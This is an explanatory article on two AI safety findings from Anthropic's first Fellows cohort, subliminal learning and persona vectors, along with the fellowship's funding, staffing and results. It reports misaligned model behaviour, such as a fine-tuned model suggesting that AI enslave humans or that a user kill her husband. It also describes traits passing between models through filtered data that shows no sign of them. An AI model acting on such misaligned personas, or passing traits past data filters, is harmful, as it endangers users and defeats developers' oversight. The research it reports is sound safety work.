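# Persona vectors and subliminal learning: two results from the first Anthropic Fellows cohort

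## The two findings and the program behind them

Subliminal learning and persona vectors are two findings about large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers in the first cohort of a fellowship at Anthropic, Claude's developer, led both projects. The results came out ten days apart in the summer of 2025.

Subliminal learning concerns what one model can pick up from another. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, prompted a model to love owls and then had it write only sequences of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384". They trained a second copy of the model on those numbers, and it came to prefer owls, although the numbers contained no mention of them. Models trained this way named their teacher model's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favorite, according to the journal's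 press release, Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against human intentions or values, spread in the same way.

The other finding concerns the internal state of a single language model, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) presents a method for finding a direction among those numbers that tracks a character trait, such as sycophancy (the habit of flattering users at the expense of accuracy). The further the model's internal state lies along the sycophancy direction, the more sycophantic its reply tends to be. Researchers can take this measurement before the reply begins.

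### The Anthropic Fellows Program

The program funds and mentors people from outside Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety research. *Introducing the Anthropic Fellows Program for AI Safety Research* announced a pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, each of whom would spend six months on a project with an Anthropic researcher without becoming an employee. Anthropic hoped to draw engineers and scientists from other technical fields into safety work, and it wanted every fellow to finish as first or joint first author of a paper. The program continued after the pilot, and by 2026 Anthropic counted more than 200 fellows since early 2025 and had shortened the term to four months.

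The dates that matter are few:

- December 2024: Anthropic announces the program on its Alignment Science Blog, with a deadline of January 20, 2025, for applications to the first cohort.
- Mid-March 2025: the planned start for that cohort.
- July 22, 2025: Cloud, Le and colleagues publish subliminal learning.
- August 1, 2025: Anthropic publishes its post on persona vectors.
- April 2026: the journal *Nature* publishes the subliminal learning paper, under the title "Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data".

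Six months from mid-March runs to mid-September, so if the cohort started on schedule, both results appeared before its term was over.

### Training a model, and training one model on another

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model makes fewer errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, developers feed the model a very large and varied body of data. In post-training, they refine the model for particular uses.

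Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Bengio and colleagues give the example of developers training a general-purpose model on a large collection of radiological images. Because a model uses the same weights for every task, training it on one subject can change its behavior on others. Both of the fellows' projects are about changes of this kind.

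The term "base model" has two uses. Bengio and colleagues use it for a model that has only been pre-trained. Cloud and colleagues use it more loosely, for whatever model an experiment starts from, and this is the sense relevant to subliminal learning. For example, OpenAI had already post-trained its small model GPT-4.1 nano before releasing it, but GPT-4.1 nano still counts as the base model of a teacher that researchers make by giving it an owl prompt.

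Two models share an initialization when their training starts from identical weights. If a developer copies a model and fine-tunes one copy on poetry and the other on tax law, the copies diverge, but each weight in one still has a counterpart in the other that started at the same value and has roughly the same function. A network trained from different random starting weights has no such correspondence with either copy, even if it performs just as well on tax law.

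Cloud and colleagues found that a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed its trait to a GPT-4.1 nano student but not to a student built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Transfer also mostly failed between different GPT models, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The researchers' explanation is that OpenAI probably trained both from the same checkpoint, or saved set of weights.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies use it to make cheaper versions of large models, and the usual definition, which Bengio and colleagues also give, has a more powerful teacher. In the owl experiment, however, the teacher and student were the same model apart from the teacher's prompt, so the teacher could pass on its preference but no extra ability.

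Developers often combine distillation with data filtering. Say a company wants a student to acquire a teacher's skill at arithmetic but not its habit of swearing. It has the teacher write thousands of worked solutions, deletes every solution that contains a swear word, and trains the student on the rest. This kind of filtering can fail because of subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that doesn't display it. In experiments by Cloud and colleagues, students acquired the traits even though the researchers kept only answers that fit a strict number format and, when the trait was misalignment, also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

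### Activations, directions and steering

A model's activations are the numbers it computes afresh for each piece of text, using weights that stay fixed while the model is in use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) points out that these lists of numbers are opaque to human readers. But each list is also a vector, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, so we can study where the points lie and in which direction they differ.

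Imagine a model with only two activations. Averaged over many flattering replies they come to (3, 1), and averaged over many frank replies to (1, 1). The difference between the two averages is the persona vector for sycophancy in this toy model:

$$v = (3, 1) - (1, 1) = (2, 0)$$

Now the model produces a new reply with activations (2.5, 4). Only the first number counts along the direction of *v*, and 2.5 is three quarters of the way from the frank average to the flattering one. The 4 reflects something else, perhaps the topic. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, and no single one has to represent flattery. Averaging over many replies cancels out much of what the replies do not have in common.

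Steering uses the same vector to change behavior. If the toy model is at (1, 1) during a frank reply, adding (2, 0) moves it to (3, 1), among the flattering replies. Subtracting the vector moves it the opposite way. Researchers also use steering to test whether a direction produces a trait or only accompanies it, since adding a mere by-product of flattery would not produce flattery. Anthropic reported that steering with an "evil" vector led a model to talk about unethical acts, and that a "hallucination" vector led it to make up information.

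Later work showed that the two findings are closely related. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) showed on two downloadable models that a prompt such as "You love cats" affects a teacher much as a steering vector would, and that training a student on the teacher's number sequences instills a similar vector in the student. A direction in activation space therefore accounts for most of the effect that the subliminal learning team found, and the persona vectors team was measuring directions of this kind.

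### Open weights and public interfaces

Researchers outside a company can access its models in two ways, and the type of access determines which experiments they can run. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A researcher who runs Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a rented machine, for example, can read its activations and change them while it is generating a sentence. Other models are available only through a public interface, or API, which lets researchers send text to the company's computers and get text back. Some companies will also fine-tune a model on a dataset that a customer uploads, but the customer never receives the weights.

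The owl experiment needs a prompt, some outputs and a fine-tuning service, so it works with either closed or open-weight models, and Cloud and colleagues used both. Computing persona vectors requires a model's activations, which an ordinary text interface does not expose, so the demonstrations in Anthropic's post use two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This choice also suited the program, because Anthropic had told applicants to expect publicly available APIs and open-source models for all projects.

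Researchers can use a model through a company's interface only as long as the company provides access. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of model retirements, gives October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4.1 nano and January 6, 2027 as the date from which existing customers can no longer create fine-tuning jobs. These dates limit how long anyone can repeat the GPT-4.1 nano experiments exactly as the fellows ran them, a problem that does not arise with a downloaded copy of Qwen2.5.

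### Emergent misalignment

Both projects drew on an earlier result. Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, and fine-tuned it on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security vulnerabilities. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time, as trained. But the fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. These figures come from the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026). Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment and found it in other models too, including one of Alibaba's.

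When asked for philosophical thoughts, the model suggested that AI should enslave humans. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, it suggested having him killed as a way to start fresh. This exchange appears among the expert comments in Mew, in *AIs behaving badly* (2026). The 20% rate comes from a specific set of questions, though, and is little evidence of how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

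Why training on bad code leads to bad advice remains unclear. One hypothesis, which the computer scientist Andrew Lensen mentions in Mew's collection, is that different kinds of misbehavior activate similar parts of the network, so training one strengthens the others. Researchers can use a persona vector to measure something like this, by checking whether training on a narrow task has moved the model along an "evil" direction.

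The two teams used the finding differently. Cloud and colleagues needed a teacher model with a more harmful trait than a fondness for owls, so they fine-tuned a model on insecure code, which made it misaligned. They had this teacher write step-by-step reasoning for math problems, kept only the correct and innocent-looking examples, and trained a student on them. The student became misaligned too. The persona vectors team built similar datasets, including one of wrong answers to math questions. Training on that dataset made models more sycophantic, more likely to make things up and, surprisingly, more evil. The team then used such datasets to test ways of keeping the unwanted traits out.

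### What the fellowship supplied

Emergent misalignment came from outside Anthropic. Betley works at Truthful AI, a separate research organization, and also co-wrote the subliminal learning paper. The models came from OpenAI, Alibaba and Meta. Yet when Anthropic invited senior scientists and engineers to apply for a new residency in late 2026, it listed subliminal learning and persona vectors as work by past fellows and wrote that the program had shown how quickly newcomers can contribute to the field.

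Staff mentors, money, access to models, outside partners and publicity may all have helped the two papers, though not necessarily equally, and some of that help may have come from outside the fellowship. Crediting the program with a result means claiming that without it the work would have come later, turned out worse or not happened at all. That is harder to establish than whom the program paid. If a program picks very able applicants, they may produce good papers even if it gives them little, and people with good ideas and good collaborators might have found another sponsor.

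## What the program's documents show about mentors, money and models

Anthropic published the first cohort's terms in December 2024, before it had chosen any fellows, so the terms are good evidence of what it planned to give but weaker evidence of what each project received.

In the year before Anthropic announced the pilot, its researchers completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators, and the company concluded that it could speed up work on its own safety priorities by supporting capable people in their first safety research. The fellowship formalized such collaborations, with a fixed term and a set rate of pay.

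Not all the successes that Anthropic attributes to fellows seem to have come from the program. On its 2026 program page, Anthropic credits a fellow with a method for quickly blocking new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. But the index of Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists what appears to be the same work under November 2024, a month before the company announced the fellowship.

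### The offer to the first cohort

Each of the 10 to 15 fellows would work 40 hours a week for six months. Anthropic offered a stipend of $2,100 a week, access to benefits, and a research budget of about $10,000 per fellow per month. Mentors would suggest projects, hold weekly research meetings and discuss the work over Slack.

Fellows would not have desks at Anthropic, but those in London or the San Francisco Bay Area could use workspaces shared with other AI safety researchers and regularly visit the company's offices. Anthropic promised nobody a job, but it told applicants that several of its staff had started as outside collaborators and that doing well in the program might show that a fellow would fit in at the company.

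The planned supervision was fairly light. Each fellow would have had 26 weekly meetings over 1,040 hours of work. Slack would have added some mentoring time, but nobody has published how much. Anthropic also asked for applicants who could carry out projects independently while taking feedback on their direction. If the cohort ran as planned, the fellows did most of the labor, regardless of who came up with the ideas.

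### Money for compute, but no private models

Anthropic restricted the pilot to public interfaces and open-source models, so the fellows could not run their experiments on its private models.

The research budget may contribute to the mistake because its first listed purpose was compute, meaning processing time on the specialized chips that run and train neural networks. Paying for compute does not give someone access to a company's internal systems. A fellow could use the budget to rent chips to run a downloaded copy of Qwen, or to pay OpenAI's charges for fine-tuning a GPT model, as any other customer could. Fellows could also send questions to Claude through its public interface, but under this rule they could not read Claude's activations or experiment on a model that Anthropic had not released.

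Both papers are consistent with the rule, but Anthropic's internal work could still have influenced them, because the published terms covered the fellows' tools and not the mentors' knowledge. The mentors were employees with access to the company's own models, and a mentor who has seen an idea fail inside the company can steer a fellow away from it without showing the fellow anything confidential.

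Anthropic later loosened its wording. In a mid-2025 posting for the next cohort, it told applicants they would use external infrastructure, such as open-source models and public APIs. In a posting for the May and July 2026 cohorts, it wrote that fellows would "primarily" do so, and the University of Chicago repeats the word in its listing of the fellowship for graduate students. Some later fellows may therefore have used internal systems, but this would not be evidence about the spring of 2025.

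When Anthropic plans to give visitors access to its own tools, it advertises this. Its posting *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, for a separate fellowship aimed at philosophers, economists and other experts, offers access to internal evaluation tools and frontier Claude models. Anthropic also tells applicants for its new residency that they will work with frontier models, preferably from its San Francisco offices. The first cohort's terms did not offer such access.

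### What two fellows would cost

Under the announced terms, a stipend of $2,100 a week comes to $54,600 over 26 weeks, and another $10,000 a month for six months adds $60,000. The total is $114,600 per fellow, or about $229,000 for two fellows working on one paper.

This is the announced allowance, and actual spending may have been quite different. Anthropic pooled the research money into a collective budget of about $10,000 per fellow each month, so one project could have used several times its share while another used very little. The allowance for the whole cohort comes to between $1.15 million (for 10 fellows) and $1.72 million (for 15).

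The sum leaves out benefits, workspaces and the mentors' time. That time could be expensive. If a mentor costs $400,000 a year, which is within the range Anthropic now offers senior people in its residency, one day a week on a project for six months would cost $40,000. This is only an illustration, because the first cohort's terms include a weekly meeting but no total for mentors' hours.

The stipend probably mattered most to people who would otherwise have needed to keep another job. Six months without pay would be a serious obstacle for the mid-career professionals whom Anthropic mainly hoped to attract. Another funder could have paid the same stipend and bought the same compute, but it would have had more trouble providing regular meetings with researchers who build and study frontier models.

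### How fellows came to their projects

Anthropic narrowed the choice of subjects before it chose the people. Anthropic's mentors would lead projects in five areas:

- scalable oversight, or keeping models honest and helpful once they outperform people;
- adversarial robustness and AI control, which concern safety in unfamiliar or hostile conditions;
- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in order to study them;
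- model internals and interpretability;
- AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally.

Both findings fit this agenda. Anthropic lists subliminal learning under model organisms on its 2026 page. Persona vectors match the stated goal of the work on model internals, which was to understand models well enough to intervene on them more precisely. In January 2025, while recruiting the cohort, Anthropic also published a collection of technical safety problems it wanted to see progress on. Someone who wanted to work on a very different problem would have had little reason to apply.

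Anthropic scheduled project selection and mentor matching for March 2025 but gave no details of the procedure. Its clearest description, published later, says that mentors "pitch" project ideas to the fellows, who choose one and shape it in close collaboration with the mentor. Applicants for the October 2025 cohort had to keep several hours free for mentor matching, so by then the process involved more than filling in a form.

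If the first cohort followed the same procedure, a project's starting idea would usually have come from a mentor. A list of vetted ideas makes it much less likely that a newcomer will spend months on a question that an experienced researcher would have recognized as hopeless or already answered. A pitch still leaves a great deal to decide, including which experiments would show that a surprising result is real. The program's rules don't explain how the owl experiment or the first persona vector came about, so that account has to come from the people who worked on them.

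### Shorter terms and more money

Anthropic changed the terms considerably after the pilot. On July 29, 2025, between the publication of the two findings, it announced a new round with 32 places, according to the news site Blockchain.News. That was two to three times the size of the pilot. The table compares the first cohort's terms with those in Anthropic's postings for October 2025 and mid-2026.

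| | First cohort, March 2025 | October 2025 cohort | May and July 2026 cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Six months | About two months, with a possible four more | Four months, with a possible extension |
| Weekly stipend | $2,100 | $2,100 | $3,850 |
| Research money | About $10,000 per fellow per month, pooled | Compute and other expenses, no amount given | About $15,000 a month for compute, plus other expenses |
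| Models and tools | Public APIs and open-source models for all projects | External infrastructure | Primarily external infrastructure |
| Intended result | Paper as first or joint first author | Public output, such as a paper submission | Public output, such as a paper submission |

The 2026 program is shorter than the pilot but better funded. Rumage (2026), in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, puts the stipend at a little more than $65,000 over four months. Adding $60,000 for compute brings the total to about $125,000, which is more than the pilot's total allowance even though the program is only two thirds as long. The monthly allowance rose from about $19,000 to about $31,000. Applying the 2026 terms to 2025 would therefore overestimate the money behind the two papers and underestimate the time available for them.

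The extra time may not have mattered much. If the first cohort started on schedule, both teams published within about four and a half months, so they might also have published their papers during a 2026 fellowship, although they would have had to hurry.

The program has also expanded beyond safety research, the pilot's only subject. For the cohort due to start in January 2027, USC Viterbi (2026), the University of Southern California's engineering school, lists separate tracks in AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy.

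Some of the arrangements for fellows also became more formal, or at least Anthropic described them more fully. For the October 2025 cohort, a third-party company would employ the fellows. For the 2026 cohorts, Anthropic named Constellation as its recruiting partner, in charge of applications and interviews, and as the operator of the Berkeley workspace. It is not clear from the original announcement whether Constellation did the same for the pilot, since it mentioned only shared workspaces.

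### Publication and hiring figures

Anthropic has published three sets of results for the program, and they count different things. The first comes from a December 2025 post on X, which Blockchain.News reported in *Anthropic AI Fellows Program* (2025). The others are in Anthropic's posting for the 2026 cohorts and on its current program page.

| Date | Fellows counted | Publications | Jobs at Anthropic |
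|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | First cohort | 80% published their research as a paper | 40% joined full-time |
| January 2026 | "Previous cohorts" | Over 80% produced papers | Over 40% received a full-time offer |
| Late 2026 | More than 200 fellows since early 2025; past cohorts only for jobs | Over 65% published work | Over 35% joined full-time |

The 80% figure most likely belongs to the first cohort alone. Rumage attributes it to that cohort, and the University of Chicago's listing refers to "one of our earlier cohorts". The plural in the January posting suggests more than one cohort, but the second was not due to start until October 2025 and would have had little time to publish.

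The hiring figures are harder to reconcile. Anthropic used about 40% both for fellows who "received an offer" and for those who "joined", though the two percentages should differ because some people turn down offers. By June 2026, Rumage reported that 25 to 50% of fellows in previous cohorts had received offers. Rumage does not explain the range, but it would make sense if the rate varied a lot between cohorts or tracks.

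The early percentages describe few people. In a cohort of 10 to 15, 80% is 8 to 12 fellows and 40% is 4 to 6, so one more or one fewer fellow publishing would change the rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. The rate also counts fellows rather than papers, so two fellows who share first authorship of one paper both count.

By late 2026 the first cohort made up less than a tenth of all fellows, so the newer figures are almost entirely about later cohorts. The drop from 80% to 65% could mean that fellows produced less in shorter terms or larger cohorts. It could also be due to timing, if Anthropic's total includes fellows who had just started or were still preparing papers. "Published work" is a looser standard than a paper, which would raise the rate. Separating these effects would require a breakdown by cohort.

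Even a clear publication rate would reflect Anthropic's demanding selection of applicants as well as the program itself. For the pilot, Anthropic looked for strong experience in software or machine learning, outstanding academic or competition records, or significant open-source work. It favored applicants with research experience but did not require a background in safety. Anthropic listed the selection steps for the October 2025 cohort as references, a 90-minute Python coding screen, a 55-minute coding interview, a research discussion with a team lead and a five-hour take-home project.

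Selecting applicants for their career plans also affects the hiring rate. For the first cohort, Anthropic sought people who were excited about doing safety research full-time, including after the fellowship. By the October 2025 round, it was also looking for people interested in a full-time job at Anthropic. A company that recruits would-be employees and watches them work for months should hire many of them, even if the program teaches them nothing. The rate depends, too, on how many researchers the company needs.

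To measure the program's effect, we would need to know what similar people did without it. Suppose Anthropic admits 15 of 30 good finalists, and 12 of those 15 write a safety paper within a year. If 10 of the 15 rejected finalists also write one, supported by another job or grant, then the fellowship accounts for about 2 of the 12. The true number might be lower, because Anthropic presumably admitted the finalists it thought most promising. If only 2 of the rejected finalists write a paper, the program looks far more important. Anthropic's figures would show an 80% publication rate in both cases, because they leave out everyone the company turned away.

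## How the two projects were staffed and how they began

Twelve people wrote the two papers. Four were fellows, two were Anthropic employees, and six came from other organizations.

| | Subliminal learning | Persona vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows | Alex Cloud, Minh Le | Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi |
| Anthropic staff | Samuel Marks | Jack Lindsey |
| Truthful AI | James Chua, Jan Betley, Owain Evans | Owain Evans |
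| Elsewhere | Anna Sztyber-Betley (Warsaw University of Technology), Jacob Hilton (Alignment Research Center) | Henry Sleight (Constellation) |

The first column comes from the affiliations that Cloud and colleagues listed with their post. For persona vectors, the institutions were Anthropic, UT Austin, UC Berkeley, Constellation and Truthful AI, according to *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Chen was a doctoral student at UT Austin, and Evans lists positions at Truthful AI and UC Berkeley on his web page. By elimination, Sleight's affiliation would be Constellation, which later handled the fellowship's applications.

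Judging by the dates, all four fellows were in the first cohort. Chen and Arditi were working under the program in May 2025, and Cloud and Le listed it as their affiliation on July 22. The second cohort was not due to start until October.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and Le contributed equally and chose the order of their names at random, so the usual short citation, "Cloud et al.", names Cloud only by chance. Some press coverage made the imbalance worse. When the paper came out in *Nature*, Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* named only Cloud and Evans in its running text, and Le appeared only in the citation at the end. It described Cloud as a researcher at Anthropic, which he was by then, but he had done the work as a fellow.

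Anthropic names Marks and Evans among the project's mentors. Marks worked at Anthropic, but Evans directed another organization, Truthful AI, so some of the program's supervision came from outside the company. Evans has credited both the fellowship and Truthful AI with supporting the research. Two more of the eight authors, Chua and Betley, also came from Truthful AI. Betley had led the work on emergent misalignment, and the fellows used the method from that work to create their misaligned teacher model.

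The author list doesn't show what each of the remaining people contributed to the paper. Each did enough to share credit, but that could mean supplying the original idea, a proof, code or advice. Hilton may have contributed the paper's theorem, since his organization, the Alignment Research Center, is known for mathematical work on AI alignment.

The same problem affects the question of who first thought of training one model on another's numbers. If mentors pitched projects in 2025 as they did for later cohorts, the idea would have come from Marks or Evans. But Cloud was already thinking about distillation. In June, a month before the subliminal learning paper, he co-authored *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, which is listed in *Alex Cloud*, dblp's bibliography of his computer science papers. Unlearning means removing knowledge or a capability from a trained model, but a little more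 training often brings it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* is about using distillation to make the removal last, while the subliminal learning paper is about distillation passing on something unwanted. Cloud's work on both makes it plausible that he helped to frame the question, but doesn't show that he raised it first.

According to the notes for a podcast interview with Le, *Inside the Viral Subliminal Learning AI Paper with author Minh Le*, the team originally planned to use a teacher that loved eagles but switched to owls because they have fewer associations that could add noise. The eagle is a national symbol of the United States, for example, so a skeptic might have wondered whether a number such as 1776 was a reference to it.

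The result depends on the numbers being unrelated in meaning to the trait, and judging by the switch, the team was already worried about this while choosing the animal. But the switch was a decision about how to make the experiment convincing, and by then someone already had the idea for the experiment.

### The search that Chen and Arditi gave up

The early history of persona vectors is easier to follow because Chen and Arditi published a project they had abandoned. In May 2025, with Lindsey as their mentor, they tried to find out what changes inside a model when it becomes emergently misaligned. They later released the results as *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025).

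Their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a separate neural network that learns to express a model's activations as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a very long list. Researchers can often tell what a feature responds to, such as sarcasm or fraud, by reading the texts that activate it most.

Chen and Arditi trained autoencoders on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 131,072 features each. They then fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice, which made them misaligned on subjects other than medicine. To find out what had changed, they ran the same medical questions through each model before and after fine-tuning and recorded the activations just before the reply began. Subtracting the "before" average from the "after" average gives a vector *d*, the overall shift. They compared *d* with the direction *f* of each feature using the cosine of the angle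 between them:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{d \cdot f}{\lVert d \rVert \, \lVert f \rVert}$$

A score of 1 would mean that the model had shifted exactly in the feature's direction, and 0 that the shift was unrelated to the feature. The researchers kept the 200 highest-scoring features at each layer, had Claude suggest descriptions, and picked ten per model that seemed relevant to misalignment.

The scores were low in absolute terms. The highest of Llama's ten was 0.134, for a feature that responds to toxic and discriminatory speech. But in Llama's 4,096-dimensional activation space, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016, so the match was far better than chance. Still, fine-tuning had moved the model in many ways at once, and a single feature with that score accounts for less than 2% of the squared length of the shift.

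The pair also steered the models with one feature at a time to see which features caused misalignment. They wrote 32 multiple-choice questions, such as whether to keep or return a lost wallet with $500 in it, and measured how much each feature raised the probability of the bad answer. They admitted the test was crude, since a feature that just made the model prefer option A could also do well on it. Longer answers were more revealing. With one feature turned up, Llama talked about causing a nuclear meltdown. Another feature responds to requests for nonsense. When asked how to make a quick buck with that one turned up, Llama recommended folding a paper clip 17 times to open a rift to an ice cream parlor.

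Removing the ten features from a single layer made the misaligned models misbehave considerably less, but did not eliminate the misbehavior. Many of the "bad" features became stronger even when Chen and Arditi fine-tuned a model on *good* medical advice, though usually by less. They said this confused them, and suggested with very low confidence that the original chat models strongly suppress these features, so almost any further training uncovers them a little.

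They stopped when they learned that OpenAI was doing similar work.

### OpenAI's version

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, published that June, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) began by showing that emergent misalignment occurs well beyond training on insecure code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight other domains, including health, law, car maintenance and personal finance, and then write correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the incorrect answers from any one of these domains made it broadly misaligned. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

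To find the cause, they used an autoencoder with 2.1 million features and ranked the features by how much their activation rose after fine-tuning, measured on 44 questions chosen to bring out misaligned behavior. They tested the top 1,000 by steering and identified the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. They called the most effective one the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The feature was active in every misaligned model they examined, sometimes before their ordinary tests of the model's answers detected a problem.

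Two other results made the persona explanation more convincing. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which a model gets only a score for each answer and no examples of bad ones, and misalignment emerged anyway. A score contains very little information, so the training probably drew out something like a bad character that the model already had. Some of the reasoning models trained this way also wrote in their working notes that they were adopting a "bad boy persona".

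The fellows had reached similar findings with far fewer resources. Both teams found features for sarcasm and features that respond to well-known "jailbreak" prompts, in which a user tells the chatbot to play an evil or rule-free character. But OpenAI's autoencoder had about 16 times as many features, and the fellows estimated that it had trained on 200 times as much text. OpenAI's researchers could also examine the internals of GPT-4o, the model in which Betley's team had first found the effect, while the fellows could not. The fellows were unlikely to reach the main result on this question before a well-equipped company did.

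The fellows' unfinished work showed that the persona features were not peculiar to GPT-4o. They also released their autoencoders, which Decode Research put on its public site Neuronpedia in September 2025. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* has since reported that fine-tuning also weakens some features, and that strengthening these again can realign a misaligned model. In Bonn, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models for *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* and again found features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation. Steering with individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

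### From the abandoned search to persona vectors

Judging by the methods, much of the May project carried over into persona vectors. The two fellows, their mentor, and the two models were the same. Both projects depend on subtracting one average activation from another and steering with a direction to see whether it changes behavior. In both, the researchers also took readings just before the model starts its reply, where Chen and Arditi had found a lot of information about what it was going to say.

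In May, the pair began with a misaligned model and searched through thousands of features for the ones that had changed. For persona vectors, they instead began with the name and description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and computed its direction from responses that did and did not show it. This method needs no autoencoder and no manual sorting of features, which the pair had described as one of the weak points of their earlier method. It also let them choose a trait in advance and track it, even if it was unrelated to emergent misalignment, which OpenAI's paper had not provided a way to do.

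Judging by the similarities, Chen and Arditi seem to have reused the models and arithmetic from the abandoned project to study a different question. In its own summary of persona vectors, a version of which Anthropic also published, the team credits emergent misalignment with inspiring its training datasets and does not mention the abandoned project. The two lines of work could also have overlapped for a while. If the pair turned to persona vectors only after the May search, they had about two months before publication, which is fast but less surprising given that they already had working code for both models.

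It is also hard to say how much OpenAI helped the fellows by publishing its paper first. Without that paper, they might have spent the rest of their term on autoencoders and produced a more thorough version of their May results. Lindsey may well have influenced the decision to change direction, since newcomers want a mentor for this kind of judgment, but neither the credits nor the abandoned project's short history records who made it.

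### Evans's part in both projects

Evans is the only person on both papers. In September 2025, his web page listed them next to the emergent misalignment paper and another about models that learn to cheat on harmless tasks and then misbehave more widely. This grouping makes the two findings look like part of Truthful AI's research on how training can change a model in unintended ways. The abandoned project also drew on this research. Chen and Arditi trained their autoencoders on text that included a bad medical advice dataset by Chua and colleagues.

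This fits subliminal learning better than persona vectors. Truthful AI supplied three authors and a named mentor for the subliminal learning project, and one collaborator for persona vectors. The central technique in the persona vectors project came from interpretability research, the specialty of Lindsey and Arditi.

On the same page, Evans also invited potential collaborators to apply for the Astra Fellowship, which offered six months of funding and a place in Berkeley. An applicant with the right idea could have worked with him through that program instead of Anthropic's, though without Marks or Lindsey.

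### What the fellows brought, and where they went

Anthropic set up the program partly to bring people from other technical fields into safety research. That describes these four fellows only in part.

Cloud had already made that move. He had a doctorate in statistics from North Carolina State University and had done applied research at Riot Games and Amazon, according to *Alex Cloud*, a profile published by MATS, an independent program that trains AI safety researchers. He then worked as a MATS fellow on gradient routing, a training method that he, Jacob Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues designed to confine particular capabilities to chosen parts of a network. The team paid for some of this work with a grant through Manifund, a funding platform. In an update to its backers, the team said that the money had been critical for one set of results and that Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler were advising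 two further projects.

Arditi's past work matched the fellowship project even more closely. In another MATS project, in the winter of 2023–24, Arditi led the research for *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which traced a chat model's refusals to one direction in its activations. One of the co-authors worked at Anthropic, so Arditi had a connection with the company before the fellowship began. Wang and colleagues, the OpenAI team that got ahead of Arditi in 2025, built partly on this work and cited the paper as support for their own approach.

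Chen came from academic computer science, with two degrees from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a doctorate in progress at UT Austin since 2023, according to Chen's web page. Most of the papers listed there are about databases and graphs, but two from 2019, when Chen was an undergraduate, are about explaining what neural networks do. Chen therefore had some experience with interpretability, though apparently little with AI safety. Le had been an independent researcher. A salary and an institution may have made more difference to him than to the other three, but too little is public about his earlier work to be sure.

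Three of the four went on to Anthropic. Le took a full-time job there, and Cloud joined its Alignment Science team. If all three were among the 40% of the first cohort who had joined by December 2025, they made up at least half of those four to six hires. A prominent paper probably helped, but it's hard to tell how much, because the abilities that produced the papers would also have impressed an employer. Arditi kept publishing on language models. *Andy Arditi*, a list of Arditi's papers, includes a September 2025 paper on detecting made-up names and facts in long answers and a December paper on how narrow training can corrupt a model.

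*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, April 2026) lists Chen as a core contributor with an Anthropic affiliation. Lindsey was the senior author. The method is related to persona vectors. The team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged the model's activations over the stories for one emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. Steering with the "blissful" vector increased the model's preference for an activity, and steering with the "hostile" vector reduced it. A year earlier, the fellowship's terms had not allowed Chen to read the activations of Anthropic's own models.

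## Subliminal learning: the experiments and the theorem

The main difficulty with the owl experiment is ruling out ordinary ways the preference could have reached the student, such as through numbers that people already associate with owls.

### How a student acquires a preference

Cloud and colleagues followed the same steps for every trait. They prompted or fine-tuned a teacher model to have the trait, then had it generate data in a narrow domain: number sequences, computer code, or step-by-step reasoning for math problems. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the teacher's base model on the rest, and tested this student for the trait.

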